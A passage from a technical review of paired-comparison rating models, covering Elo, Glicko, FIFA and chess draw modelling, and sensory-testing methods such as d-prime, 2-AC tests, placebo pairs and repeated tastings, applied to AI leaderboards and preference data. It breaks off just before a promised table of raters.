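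In reward-model data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so raters don't compare three responses with one another. Any cycle that a reward model predicts among three responses is therefore an extrapolation. To check it, developers would have to collect all three comparisons for some sets of three responses, showing each pair several times in both orders.

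## How sports ratings are fitted and validated

Sports federations have used paired-comparison models to rate players and teams since the 1960s. Sports results pose many of the same problems as preference data: draws are common, playing at home or moving first helps, and some teams never meet. Statisticians usually test a rating system by using it to forecast results not yet included in the ratings. These tests have exposed wrong assumptions that were not apparent from the published rankings.

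### Elo as a Bradley–Terry fit in small steps

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised his rating system in the late 1950s. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a stretched scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and one unit of log-odds is 173.7 points. Before a game, player $i$'s expected score against player $j$ is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

After the game, player $i$'s rating becomes

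$$R_i + K\,(y - E)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500 and $K = 20$, the higher-rated player's expected score is 0.64. A win adds $20 \times 0.36 = 7.2$ points to that player's rating, a draw subtracts 2.8 and a loss subtracts 12.8.

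The Elo rule follows from the likelihood. The slope of the log-probability of a result with respect to $i$'s score is $1 - E$ when $i$ wins and $-E$ when $i$ loses, where $E$ is the predicted probability that $i$ wins. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that Elo moves both ratings slightly in the direction that makes the latest result more likely, then discards the game. An ordinary fit repeats such steps over all the games together until the likelihood stops improving. Elo's rule matches the likelihood step only with the logistic curve. Elo's original version used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that it lacks a factor needed in the corresponding step for Thurstone's model.

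Because $K$ stays fixed, a player's rating keeps fluctuating even when their strength is constant. With $K = 20$, the standard deviation of the rating is about 42 points if the player meets only equal opponents with accurate ratings and no game is drawn. If the player suddenly improves, the rating takes about 24 games to cover half the difference between their old and new strength. Doubling $K$ halves that delay to 12 games but raises the standard deviation to 60 points.

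*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) proves that Elo learns Bradley–Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. But Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit when the full history is available. Tang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model because Bradley–Terry was more stable.

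### What Glicko and TrueSkill add

Elo takes the same size of step for a newcomer as for a veteran with the same $K$. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in the 1990s, also records how uncertain each rating is. This "rating deviation" is the standard deviation of the player's estimated strength. If it equals $\phi$ in log-odds and the opponent's rating is exact, one game changes the player's score by

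$$\frac{y - E}{1/\phi^2 + E(1-E)}$$

When a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1500, the winner gains 5 points if their rating deviation is 50 and 88 points if it is 250. These gains correspond to Elo $K$-factors of 14 and 244.

Glicko also accounts for uncertainty about the opponent by multiplying the gap by $1/\sqrt{1 + 3\phi_j^2/\pi^2}$, where $\phi_j$ is the opponent's deviation. If that deviation is 250 points, the 1600 player's expected score falls from 64% to 61%.

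Glicko accounts for change over time by increasing every player's rating deviation between rating periods, so the rating of a player who returns after a long break changes quickly again. Glicko-2 adds a volatility for each player, which lets the ratings of erratic players change faster.

TrueSkill also gives each player a mean and a standard deviation, but uses normal noise, as Thurstone did. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) notes that TrueSkill extends naturally to teams and to games with many players, because it infers all participants' skills jointly from the result.

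*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) treats all these systems as variants of Elo, since each gives a player one strength and adjusts it in small steps. Tracking uncertainty does not fix a wrong formula for predicting outcomes. The paper cites a study of about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley–Terry model fitted the results poorly.

### Home advantage

Rating systems usually handle home advantage by adding a fixed number of points to the home team's rating before calculating the expected score. This bonus is the order effect $b$ in different units. A bonus of 100 points equals 0.58 in log-odds, so when two equal teams play and don't draw, the home team wins 64% of the time. Most leagues also balance the order by having every pair of teams play once at each team's ground.

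Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, split home advantage into an effect of the crowd and an effect of travel. The two always occur together in ordinary matches, but the data include 21,549 club matches without spectators, mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the visitors still had to travel. The two estimated effects were about equal. Showing a judge the same content at two lengths is a similar method, since it changes the length and keeps the content fixed.

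Home advantage has also shrunk. In the early 2000s, home teams earned about 0.65 more points per match than visitors (three points for a win, one for a draw). The difference had fallen to 0.49 by 2018, before the pandemic, and was 0.39 in 2025. A constant estimated from the whole period would be too large for current matches. An order effect estimated from old votes could go out of date in the same way.

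A model can also inadvertently include home advantage twice. In *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) added a home bonus to Glicko-2 and found that the log loss of their win, draw and loss forecasts stayed the same to six decimal places. This is probably because their draw formula has two adjustable thresholds on the gap between the teams, and shifting both has the same effect as a home bonus.

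### The draw rate implied by the FIFA ranking

FIFA, the governing body of world soccer, has ranked men's national teams with a version of Elo since 2018. The system's $K$ ranges from 5 for minor friendlies to 60 for the last rounds of the World Cup. In *FIFA ranking*, Szczecinski and Roatis (2022) tested this system on 2,964 matches played between June 2018 and October 2021.

FIFA's rules specify an expected score but no probability of a draw. Elo counts a draw as half a win, which amounts to a Davidson model with a tie parameter of 2, so equal teams should draw half their matches. Teams actually drew 24% of matches at neutral grounds and 22% of the others. Unequal teams draw less often, so this gap alone doesn't refute the rules. But the model predicts 24% only if the favourite's expected score in a typical match is about 86%.

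Szczecinski and Roatis tested the assumption by predicting each match with a model fitted to all the others. Assigning equal probability to the three outcomes gives a log loss of 1.099.

| Model | Log loss | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| FIFA's importance weights, tie parameter 2 | 0.960 | 55% |
| Equal weights, tie parameter 2 | 0.948 | 56% |
| The same, with home advantage | 0.918 | 56% |
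| The same, with a fitted tie parameter of 0.8 | 0.860 | 61% |
| The same, with weights for goal difference | 0.852 | 62% |

Lowering the tie parameter from 2 to 0.8 made the biggest difference. At 0.8, the model predicts that equal teams draw 29% of the time. The change also explains the jump in accuracy, because at 2 the model makes a draw the most likely result whenever the log-odds gap between the teams is below 1.39, and at 0.8 it never does.

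FIFA's importance weights gave worse predictions than equal weights, and weights fitted to the data did not improve on equal weights. The data include only 64 World Cup matches, so the best weight for those remains uncertain. Estimating the tie parameter from the overall share of draws, without any fitting, gave values of 0.61 to 0.63 and a log loss of 0.868. These values are a little low because the calculation assumes that the two teams in every match are equally strong.

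This test uses later matches to predict earlier ones and assumes that strengths stayed constant for three years, so it checks the outcome formula more than how well the ranking forecasts.

The gain from using goal difference is small, but the method is relevant to raters who say "slightly better" or "much better". *G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) avoids arbitrary weights by treating narrow and clear wins as separate outcomes, each with its own probability. The update is still $K$ times the difference between the actual and expected scores, but a narrow win gets a lower score than a clear one. Davidson's model is the special case with three outcomes.

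Special rules can distort ratings too. FIFA does not deduct points from teams that lose knockout matches, and it counts a penalty shoot-out win as 0.75 and a loss as 0.5. In 124 matches, these rules created 1,739 rating points, which went to teams that reached the later rounds.

### Draws and first-move advantage that grow with strength

A single tie parameter does not suit chess, where strong players make fewer mistakes and draw more often. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman lets both the tie parameter and the advantage of playing white, and so moving first, depend on the two players' average strength $m = (s_i + s_j)/2$:

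$$\nu_{ij} = e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 m}, \qquad b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 m)$$

These expressions replace the constants in the order-effect version of Davidson's model. If $\beta_1$ is positive, two strong players draw more often than two weak players with the same gap in strength. If $\alpha_1$ is positive, strong players gain more from playing white than weak players do. Adding a constant to every strength still leaves the fit unchanged, because $\beta_0$ and $\alpha_0$ can absorb it.

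Glickman first looked at 19,453 international chess games between players with similar ratings. Draws were clearly more common when the players' average rating was higher. White's share of the decisive games rose slightly at most. Glickman calls the evidence for this rise less conclusive, and Edwards finds it unconvincing.

The main test used 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments pair players of very different strengths in the early rounds and players of similar strength later. Glickman compared six models by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which combines a measure of poor fit with a penalty for model complexity, so lower values are better.

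| White's advantage | Draw parameter | DIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | 44,713 |
| Constant | Constant | 44,658 |
| Depends on strength | Constant | 44,553 |
| None | Depends on strength | 43,956 |
| Constant | Depends on strength | 44,086 |
| Depends on strength | Depends on strength | 43,821 |

The three models with a varying draw parameter all did better than the three with a constant one. The smaller differences in the table look unreliable. Adding a constant advantage for white made the fourth model worse, even though white clearly has an advantage in the data. When Glickman repeated the comparison without using the players' earlier ratings, the simplest model came second of the six.

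The estimates are better evidence. The draw effect $\beta_1$ is well established, at 0.120 with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. The growth in white's advantage, $\alpha_1$, was 0.037, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.074. Even if this growth is real, it raises white's share of decided games only from 54.5% between equal players rated 1500 to 55.4% between equal players about 350 points stronger.

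The players' earlier ratings mattered far more than any of these terms. Using them to set the prior for each player's strength lowered the DIC by about 10,000, probably because each player had only about eight games in a tournament. Glickman did not test the models on held-out games.

### A rating system for correspondence chess

In 2021, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) asked Glickman to replace its Elo system, which barely distinguished between the best players. ICCF players may take weeks over a move and consult chess engines, and the best draw about 95% of their games with each other.

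*Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) combines the new outcome model with Glicko's method of tracking uncertainty. Every three months, the system updates each player's mean and standard deviation from that quarter's games, then increases the standard deviation to allow for changes in ability. The update uses an approximation that needs one calculation per player. In a check on 17,414 single games, ratings moved by 7 points on average, and the approximation differed from a more exact calculation by about 1.3 points.

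Glickman set the constants using 392,658 games from 2016 to early 2022. For each candidate set of constants, the system processed the first 20 quarters, then forecast each of the last five before using that quarter's results. The best forecasts came from a draw parameter that rose steeply with strength, but the ICCF adopted a less steep increase.

| Rating of both players | Draws, US Chess Open | Draws, correspondence chess, best forecasts | Draws, correspondence chess, adopted |
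|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 24% | 42% | 60% |
| 2000 | 31% | 79% | 71% |
| 2500 | 38% | 95% | 80% |

Officials at the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) expected members to reject the version that forecast best. It would have given many top players ratings above 3000, and a typical player's strength could have shifted by 80 points in a quarter, compared with 25 in the adopted version. It also changed top players' ratings too little after draws to solve the original problem. The federation's congress voted against including the advantage of playing white, despite the statistical case for it, because of concerns about fairness and ease of interpretation.

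Glickman also overrode the model's treatment of draws. If strong players draw more often, a draw between two equally rated players is evidence that both are strong, so the model raises both their ratings. The adopted system leaves their ratings unchanged, because otherwise players could gain points by agreeing to draws with each other.

In the last five quarters, the adopted system had favoured the winner in 85% of decided games. However, Glickman gives no comparable figure for the old Elo ratings, so it is unclear how much forecasts improved. The system has been in use since 2023.

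### Scoring forecasts

A sequential test goes through the games in date order, forecasting each one before using its result. Constants such as $K$ and the tie parameter come from an earlier period and stay fixed during the test. Three forecast scores are common for games that can end in a draw. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others.

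- Log loss is $-\log p_k$ for the outcome that occurred.
- The Brier score is $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$.
- The ranked probability score (RPS) is $\tfrac12\big[(p_1 - y_1)^2 + (p_1 + p_2 - y_1 - y_2)^2\big]$.

The table scores four forecasts of a match that the home team won.

| Home / draw / away | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
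| 50% / 20% / 30% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2% / 28% / 70% | 3.91 | 1.53 | 0.73 |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily and has no upper limit. Only the RPS gives the second and third forecasts different scores, because it treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. The RPS would suit votes with a single tie option, which falls between the two wins, but a vote for "both are bad" has no natural place in that order.

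Log losses from different papers may not be comparable. Shelopugin and Sirotkin average three yes-or-no losses, one for each outcome, so the 50/30/20 forecast scores 0.42 instead of 0.69.

An average score can hide errors in small groups of games, so a separate calibration check compares actual and expected scores within each group. Shelopugin and Sirotkin did this for leagues whose clubs play abroad. Across 142 leagues, the average error was 0.042 points per match (a win counts as 1), and chance alone would produce 0.040. But Japanese clubs scored 0.111 points per match more than expected over 181 matches, a gap more than three times the standard error.

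Analysts can test whether one model forecasts better than another by bootstrapping the difference between their forecast losses. Each resample includes the same games, and so the same upsets, for both models, so the difference varies much less than either model's own loss.

Betting odds are a demanding benchmark because bettors know about injuries and line-ups. Nguyen and Tran tested forecasts on 1,140 matches from three seasons of the English Premier League. Standard Glicko-2 had a log loss of 0.998, their tuned version 0.993 and the betting market 0.980. The tuned version closed about 30% of the gap to the market, but the paper gives no interval for such a small improvement.

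### A test on 1.2 million soccer matches

Shelopugin and Sirotkin ran the largest of these tests, on club matches from 252 leagues. They estimated the constants on seasons before 2021 and forecast the matches since then. Their modified Glicko model includes home advantage and Glickman's outcome formula, and starts each club at a level estimated for its league. They compared it with Elo and with score models, which predict each team's goals from its recent form and convert those predictions into win, draw and loss probabilities. The table uses their version of log loss.

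| Model | Domestic matches (301,671) | International matches (9,481) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.5909 | 0.5980 |
| Best score model | 0.5842 | 0.5633 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.5845 | 0.5550 |
| Average of the last two | 0.5811 | 0.5545 |

In international matches, the modified model's loss was 0.043 below Elo's, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.047. In domestic matches, it was 0.006 below Elo's and no better than the score models'.

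The large gain on international matches came from the leagues' starting levels rather than Glicko's treatment of uncertainty. When the researchers removed those levels, the prediction loss on international matches rose by 0.044, which is about the whole advantage over Elo. Their Elo baseline started every club at the same rating. Elo with the leagues' starting levels would probably have come close to the modified model, but the researchers did not test this. Glicko-2's volatility made almost no difference.

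Starting levels matter because domestic matches show only how clubs compare within a league. International matches link the leagues, but they make up less than 3% of the data. The researchers therefore gave these matches 4 to 10 times the usual weight when estimating the constants. They left Russian leagues out of their published table because Russian clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022.

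In soccer, unlike in chess, the estimated effect of the competitors' strength on the tie parameter was close to zero, but draws were rarer when both teams were likely to score. If two equal teams score independently, the chance of a draw falls from 29% when each is expected to score 1.1 goals to 23% when each is expected to score 1.6. Arena votes may be closer to soccer in this respect, since the prompt affects their tie rate more than the models' ratings do.

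### What carries over to preference data

Most of these checks work for AI leaderboards with little change. Leaderboard operators can forecast each vote before using it to update the ratings, compare the predicted tie rate with the observed rate, and check calibration separately for each language or topic. When several judges compare the same answers, the bootstrap should resample prompts instead of single votes. The soccer results also show the need to tune the baseline well and to check the links between groups of models that rarely face each other.

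Updating ratings after each result, as Elo does, is less useful for language models than for soccer teams, which change every season. A language model with fixed weights stays the same, so an ordinary fit to all the votes gives more precise ratings than Elo. The voters and their prompts can still change. Predicting later votes from earlier ones would reveal such a change, but a random split of the votes could hide it by mixing old and new votes in both parts.

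The bigger difference between sports and preference data is that games have an objective result and no rater. Home advantage helps a team score real goals. A model that forecasts game results well has captured what the league rewards, but one that forecasts votes well may have captured raters' preference for long answers.

Preference data also lack a betting market to show how much better forecasts could be. Researchers can partly make up for this by having raters judge the same pairs again and measuring how often they repeat their verdicts, which isn't possible in sports because a soccer match can't be replayed under identical conditions.

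## How sensory testing fits and validates its models

Food companies use paired comparisons to test whether people can tell two products apart and which one they like better. In typical cases described in Linander's *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing* (2018), a company changes a supplier or makes a recipe healthier and hopes that customers won't notice. Unlike a sports league, the company can have the same person judge the same pair again. It can also serve two samples of the same product to see how people answer when there is no difference.

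### D-prime

D-prime, written $d'$, is the distance between two products in units of perceptual noise, which is the standard deviation of the impressions of one product, so $d'$ equals the score difference $s_i - s_j$ in Thurstone's Case V. A taster asked which of two drinks is sweeter is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, which is 76% when $d' = 1$. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 76% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.15 in log-odds.

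In other tests, assessors answer different questions about the same products. Christensen's *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* gives a formula for converting $d'$ into the probability of a correct answer in each test.

| Test | Question | $d' = 0$ | $d' = 1$ | $d' = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | Which of two samples is sweeter? | 50% | 76% | 92% |
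| 3-AFC | Which of three samples is sweetest? (Two are the same.) | 33% | 63% | 87% |
| Duo-trio | Which of two samples matches the reference? | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Triangle | Which of three samples is the odd one out? | 33% | 42% | 60% |

AFC stands for "alternative forced choice". The last two tests are harder because the taster doesn't know what kind of difference to look for and has to judge which samples are most alike, rather than pick the strongest impression. A $d'$ of 1 is consistent with both 76% correct answers in one test and 42% in another, so a company that compared only the percentages might wrongly think that the products had changed.

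In *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, Bi and Kuesten (2025) describe $d'$ values from 0.5 to 1 as small, 1 to 2 as moderate and above 2 as large, but warn that no single cut-off suits every application. In preference tests, $d'$ can be negative, and its sign shows which product people prefer.

### The 2-AC test

The 2-alternative choice (2-AC) test adds a third answer, "no difference" or "no preference". Its model is Glenn and David's tie model in the units of $d'$. With a threshold of $\tau$ and a positive $d'$ favouring B,

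$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau - d'}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad P(\text{A or no preference}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

and B takes the remaining probability.

Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, show how to fit the model, and work through a small example in the *R-companion* to the paper. Of ten people, two prefer A, two have no preference and six prefer B. The calculation takes three steps:

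- The shares choosing A, and choosing A or no preference, are 0.2 and 0.4. A standard normal distribution has these shares below −0.842 and −0.253.
- Multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives −1.190 and −0.358, which estimate $-\tau - d'$ and $\tau - d'$.
- Half the distance between them is the threshold, $\tau = 0.42$. Their midpoint with the sign reversed is $d' = 0.77$.

With ten answers, the standard errors are about 0.27 for $\tau$ and 0.54 for $d'$, so these data are consistent with no preference.

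The model has two parameters, and the three answer categories give two free proportions, so it fits the results for a single pair exactly, whether or not its assumptions are right. Testing those assumptions requires further data, such as results from more products, repeated tastings or pairs of identical samples.

### The link to ordered probit regression

Ordered probit regression is a standard method for outcomes that fall into ordered categories. It assumes a normally distributed quantity behind the answers and estimates the cut-points, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that divide it into categories. Here the categories are "A", "no preference" and "B", and the cut-points convert directly:

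$$\tau = \frac{\theta_2 - \theta_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d' = -\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{\sqrt2}$$

General statistical software can therefore fit the 2-AC model and add explanatory variables to it. In another of the companion's examples, 100 women split 20/20/60 between A, no preference and B, while 100 men split 10/20/70. A regression with one threshold for everyone estimates $d'$ at about 0.8 for women and 1.2 for men, and the difference is not quite significant ($p = 0.066$). Separate fits give thresholds of 0.42 and 0.54, close enough to make a shared threshold reasonable. An analyst of preference labels could use the same regression with display order or answer length as the variable, though the limits on identifying length bias would still apply.

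### Preferences between identical samples

In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed pairs of cigarettes to smokers' homes and asked which they preferred. The two cigarettes were essentially identical, since they came from the beginning and end of the same production run. About 40% of smokers preferred one, 40% the other, and 20% had no preference. They did this with four brands and 1,787 people, and the results agreed closely across brands.

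Sensory scientists call such a pair a placebo pair. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical samples of potato chips, orange juice and cookies. The usual explanation is that people infer from the test what the experimenter wants. Someone asked which of two samples is better may assume that the samples differ and feel that answering "no preference" is a failure.

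The 2-AC model can explain preferences between identical products by noise in people's impressions. Two sips of the same juice can taste different, and a taster with a low threshold will state a preference. With no average difference between the products ($d' = 0$) and a threshold of $\tau = 0.36$, the model reproduces the cigarette results exactly. The placebo pair measures how often people state a preference when the products are the same, but it cannot show whether they do so because of this noise or to please the experimenter.

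Kim and colleagues also had people rate how much they liked each sample, and counted unequal ratings as a preference. This produced slightly fewer false preferences, and a six-point scale produced the fewest. They attribute that result to the scale having fewer categories, which makes two ratings more likely to be equal. In preference datasets that treat equal scores from an LLM judge as ties, the tie rate likewise depends partly on how many points the scale has.

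### Comparing real pairs with placebo pairs

Placebo pairs, in which the two products are identical, give analysts a better baseline than an even split. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), a cross-cultural study of over 2,000 consumers, proposed using the answers to these pairs as the expected frequencies in a chi-squared test. Ennis and Ennis later suggested establishing an "identicality norm" for each product category, which is the expected share of answers that state a preference between identical products. For the cigarettes, the norm would be 80%.

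Researchers can use a norm to detect divided preferences even if each person tastes the pair only once. Suppose half of consumers prefer A with a $d'$ of 2, the other half prefer B equally strongly, and everyone has the cigarette threshold of 0.36.

| Pair | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical samples | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Real pair, nobody perceives a difference | 40% | 20% | 40% |
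| Real pair, two opposed groups | 46% | 8% | 46% |

Forced choices would split evenly in every row. With a "no preference" option and a norm, the drop in "no preference" answers from 20% to 8% shows that people notice a difference between A and B. Without the norm, a fit to the last row would report no average preference and a threshold of 0.14, with no sign of a problem. The method is less sensitive to milder disagreement, since "no preference" would fall only to 16% if each group's $d'$ were 1. The method also assumes that people apply the same threshold to both kinds of pair.

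The norm is itself an estimate, and a test that ignores its sampling error will find too many differences. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found this fault in the test that Ennis and Ennis had proposed, unless a very large sample had established the norm. A short calculation shows the size of the problem. If $n$ people judge the real pair and $m$ judged the placebo pair, the gap between the two sets of results has $1 + n/m$ times the variance that the test assumes. For a chi-squared test on three categories at the 5% level, the rate of false positives is then about

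$$0.05^{\,1/(1 + n/m)}$$

That figure is 22% with equal samples and still 6.6% with ten times as many placebo answers as real ones. Of the five chi-squared tests that Christensen, Ennis and colleagues compared, two had acceptable error rates and high power at typical sample sizes.

Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, take the more direct approach of fitting one Thurstone-type model to both kinds of pair. The placebo pairs have a known $d'$ of zero, so they provide information only about the threshold.

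### Excluding people who fail the placebo

Researchers have also used placebo pairs to screen people, excluding anyone who states a preference between identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, point out that this greatly reduces the sample. According to Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, it often leaves only 20% to 35% of the original group.

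Both teams tried to keep more of the sample by changing the questions. Sung and colleagues found that asking about buying rather than liking could reduce the number of people eliminated. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions that reversed the implied expectation of a preference, and kept 80% to 90% of participants. But instructions that encourage people to say "no preference" may also hide real but weak preferences, so the number of people who pass the placebo is a poor measure of how good the instructions are.

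A more basic objection to screening on one placebo pair is that it may not select more discerning people. If everyone had a threshold of 0.36, 80% would fail through noise alone, and the 20% who passed would be no more discerning than the rest. A second placebo pair would eliminate 80% of those who passed. Screening helps only to the extent that people differ in some lasting way, and one answer per person is not enough to tell whether they do.

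Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, found little sign of lasting individual differences when the products were similar. They had 90 consumers compare regular with lightly salted chips, and drinks containing 8% and 7% sugar, in three kinds of test that each included identical samples. Fewer than 30% answered "no preference" in any test. As a group, the consumers favoured the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. Individuals were inconsistent, and even people who gave the same preference twice within one test often changed it in another. Lam and colleagues conclude that results for products this similar should be aggregated, which supports modelling noisy tasters instead of removing them.

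Hiding the identical pair in a set of three can bias people against the odd sample. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) gave 256 consumers sets of three easily confused orange juices, two identical and one different. The consumers tended to prefer the identical samples to the different one. The team concluded that a three-sample preference test is invalid unless each person repeats it.

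### Repeating the same pair

Repeating a paired test can separate people who have a stable preference from people who are guessing. Mark Moody of Burke Marketing Research gives an example with two oatmeal recipes, A and B. In a single test, 250 people split 55% to 45% in favour of A. When they tasted the pair again, 97 chose A both times, 73 chose B both times and 80 switched.

Moody assumes that everyone either has a firm preference or guesses. Guessers should switch half the time, so 80 switchers imply 160 guessers, or 64% of the sample. Removing the other 80 guessers from the consistent answers leaves 57 people who prefer A and 33 who prefer B. He acknowledges that guessers may switch more than half the time if some do so on purpose to be even-handed.

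The assumption about guessing matters more. Christensen calls the division into guessers and perfect discriminators almost always unreasonable, and the oatmeal figures fit equally well without it. If nobody guessed, and 58% of people chose A with probability 0.8 while the other 42% chose B with probability 0.8, the model would also predict 97, 73 and 80. The estimate of 64% guessers therefore depends entirely on that assumption. More repeats could distinguish the two accounts. If each person tasted the pair four times, 24% would choose each recipe twice under Moody's account and 15% under the other.

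Moody recommends discarding the switchers before testing for a preference. In a database of 119 such studies, doing so revealed 13 significant differences that a single test would have missed, and a sample of 250 was on average as informative as one of 375. The gain comes from the second tasting, although Moody credits it to removing unreliable people. In the oatmeal example, the test statistic is 1.52 for the first tasting alone and 1.84 with both tastings, whether the analyst discards the switchers or keeps everyone and averages each person's two answers.

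### Beta-binomial and mixed models

Repeated answers from one person are not independent, so 500 answers from 250 people are worth less than 500 answers from 500 people. The beta-binomial model, which Christensen's *sensR* software includes, gives each person their own probability of choosing A and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean $\mu$. The variance of one person's number of A choices in $n$ tastings is then

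$$n\mu(1-\mu)\big[1 + (n-1)\gamma\big]$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 0, if everyone has the same probability, to 1, if everyone always repeats their first answer. In the oatmeal data $\gamma$ is about 0.35. The variance is therefore 1.35 times what independent answers would give, and the 500 answers carry as much information as about 370 from different people.

In tests with a correct answer, nobody should do worse than guessing in the long run, so these tests need a chance-corrected model, which keeps each person's probability of a correct answer at or above the guessing rate. Preference tests don't need this correction, since a person can consistently prefer either product.

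A Thurstonian mixed model puts the variation into $d'$ instead. Person $k$ has a distance $d'_k$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the random-effects models for raters. Averaged over people, the probability of choosing B in a forced choice is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

A model that omits individual differences therefore understates the average $d'$, by 31% if $\sigma = 1.5$. Linander, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models*, extend the model to several products at once and estimate a $d'$ for each taster. Linander's thesis then analyses patterns in these individual values across attributes such as sweetness and texture, much as the low-rank models are used to find the directions in which LLM judges disagree.

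Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff apply the idea to repeated choices between two yoghurts, with "no preference" as a third answer. Their model is an ordered probit regression with a random effect for each consumer and a term for which yoghurt was the reference. They use it to predict the answers of an average consumer and of consumers near the extremes. The table shows predictions of this kind, using invented values of 0 for the mean $d'$, 1.5 for the standard deviation and 0.36 for the threshold.

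| | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer at the 5th percentile of $d'$ | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Average consumer | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Consumer at the 95th percentile | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| All consumers together | 43% | 14% | 43% |

Many consumers have a preference even though the average consumer is indifferent, so a company that read only the last row might drop one yoghurt and lose the people who liked it. However, the model assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a consumer who often says "no preference" out of caution will look like one with a $d'$ near zero.

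Repeats are still optional in the industry. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) allows a "no preference" answer but does not cover replicated tests.

### Do different tests give the same d-prime?

If $d'$ measures the products and not the test, different tests on the same people and products should give the same value. *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) checked this for forced choice with and without a "no difference" option, using salt solutions and sparkling waters with different carbonation levels.

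| Pair | $d'$, forced choice | $d'$, with "no difference" | $p$-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt solutions | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| Sparkling water, pair 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| Sparkling water, pair 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Sparkling water, pair 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The values are close, which is good support for treating ties as differences below a threshold. It doesn't prove that the values are equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test would be more convincing, because the analyst must choose a limit in advance and show that the difference is smaller. Bi and Kuesten illustrate one with two products whose $d'$ values are 2.49 and 2.08. With a limit of 1, the products count as equivalent at the 10% level but not quite at 5%. That limit is generous, since it is as wide as Bi and Kuesten's whole "moderate" range.

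Tests agree less when they ask people to do different things. In a same-different test, people say whether two samples are the same. In a tetrad test, they sort four samples into two matching pairs. Castura, King and Findlay (2019), in *Does the τ estimate from same-different test data*, found larger distances with the same-different test than with the tetrad test, and questioned whether the two measure the same thing. They strongly advise against using the threshold from one test as the smallest difference that matters in the other. Similarly, in preference data, a tie threshold estimated from direct comparisons may not apply to scores that raters gave to each answer separately.

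### Placebo pairs, repeats and thresholds for preference labels

Developers who collect preference labels could use placebo pairs, but not by showing the same text twice, because a reader can see that the two texts match. Zheng and colleagues' LLM judges apparently detected such matches too. This is less of a problem with juice because each sip gives a new impression.

For a leaderboard, a better placebo is a pair of answers that one model wrote independently to the same prompt. Neither answer has an advantage on average, so any surplus of wins for the first one estimates the order effect. The share of ties shows how often voters declare a tie when two models are equal, which an ordinary fit has to infer from unequal models. This share is not the tie rate for equally good answers, because one of the two will often be better by luck. Reward models score single responses, so they would need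 pairs that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as wording, and someone would have to check that the difference is neutral.

Repeats are simpler to add, since a labelling project could send a few hundred pairs back to the same people after a delay. The oatmeal example suggests asking some people four times or more, because two answers per person aren't enough to tell guessers from people with mild preferences.

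A separate threshold would help developers tell noisy raters from cautious ones. Both $d'$ and $\tau$ are in units of the rater's own noise, so doubling the noise halves both, while extra caution raises only $\tau$. The table shows three raters judging a pair in which B is better.

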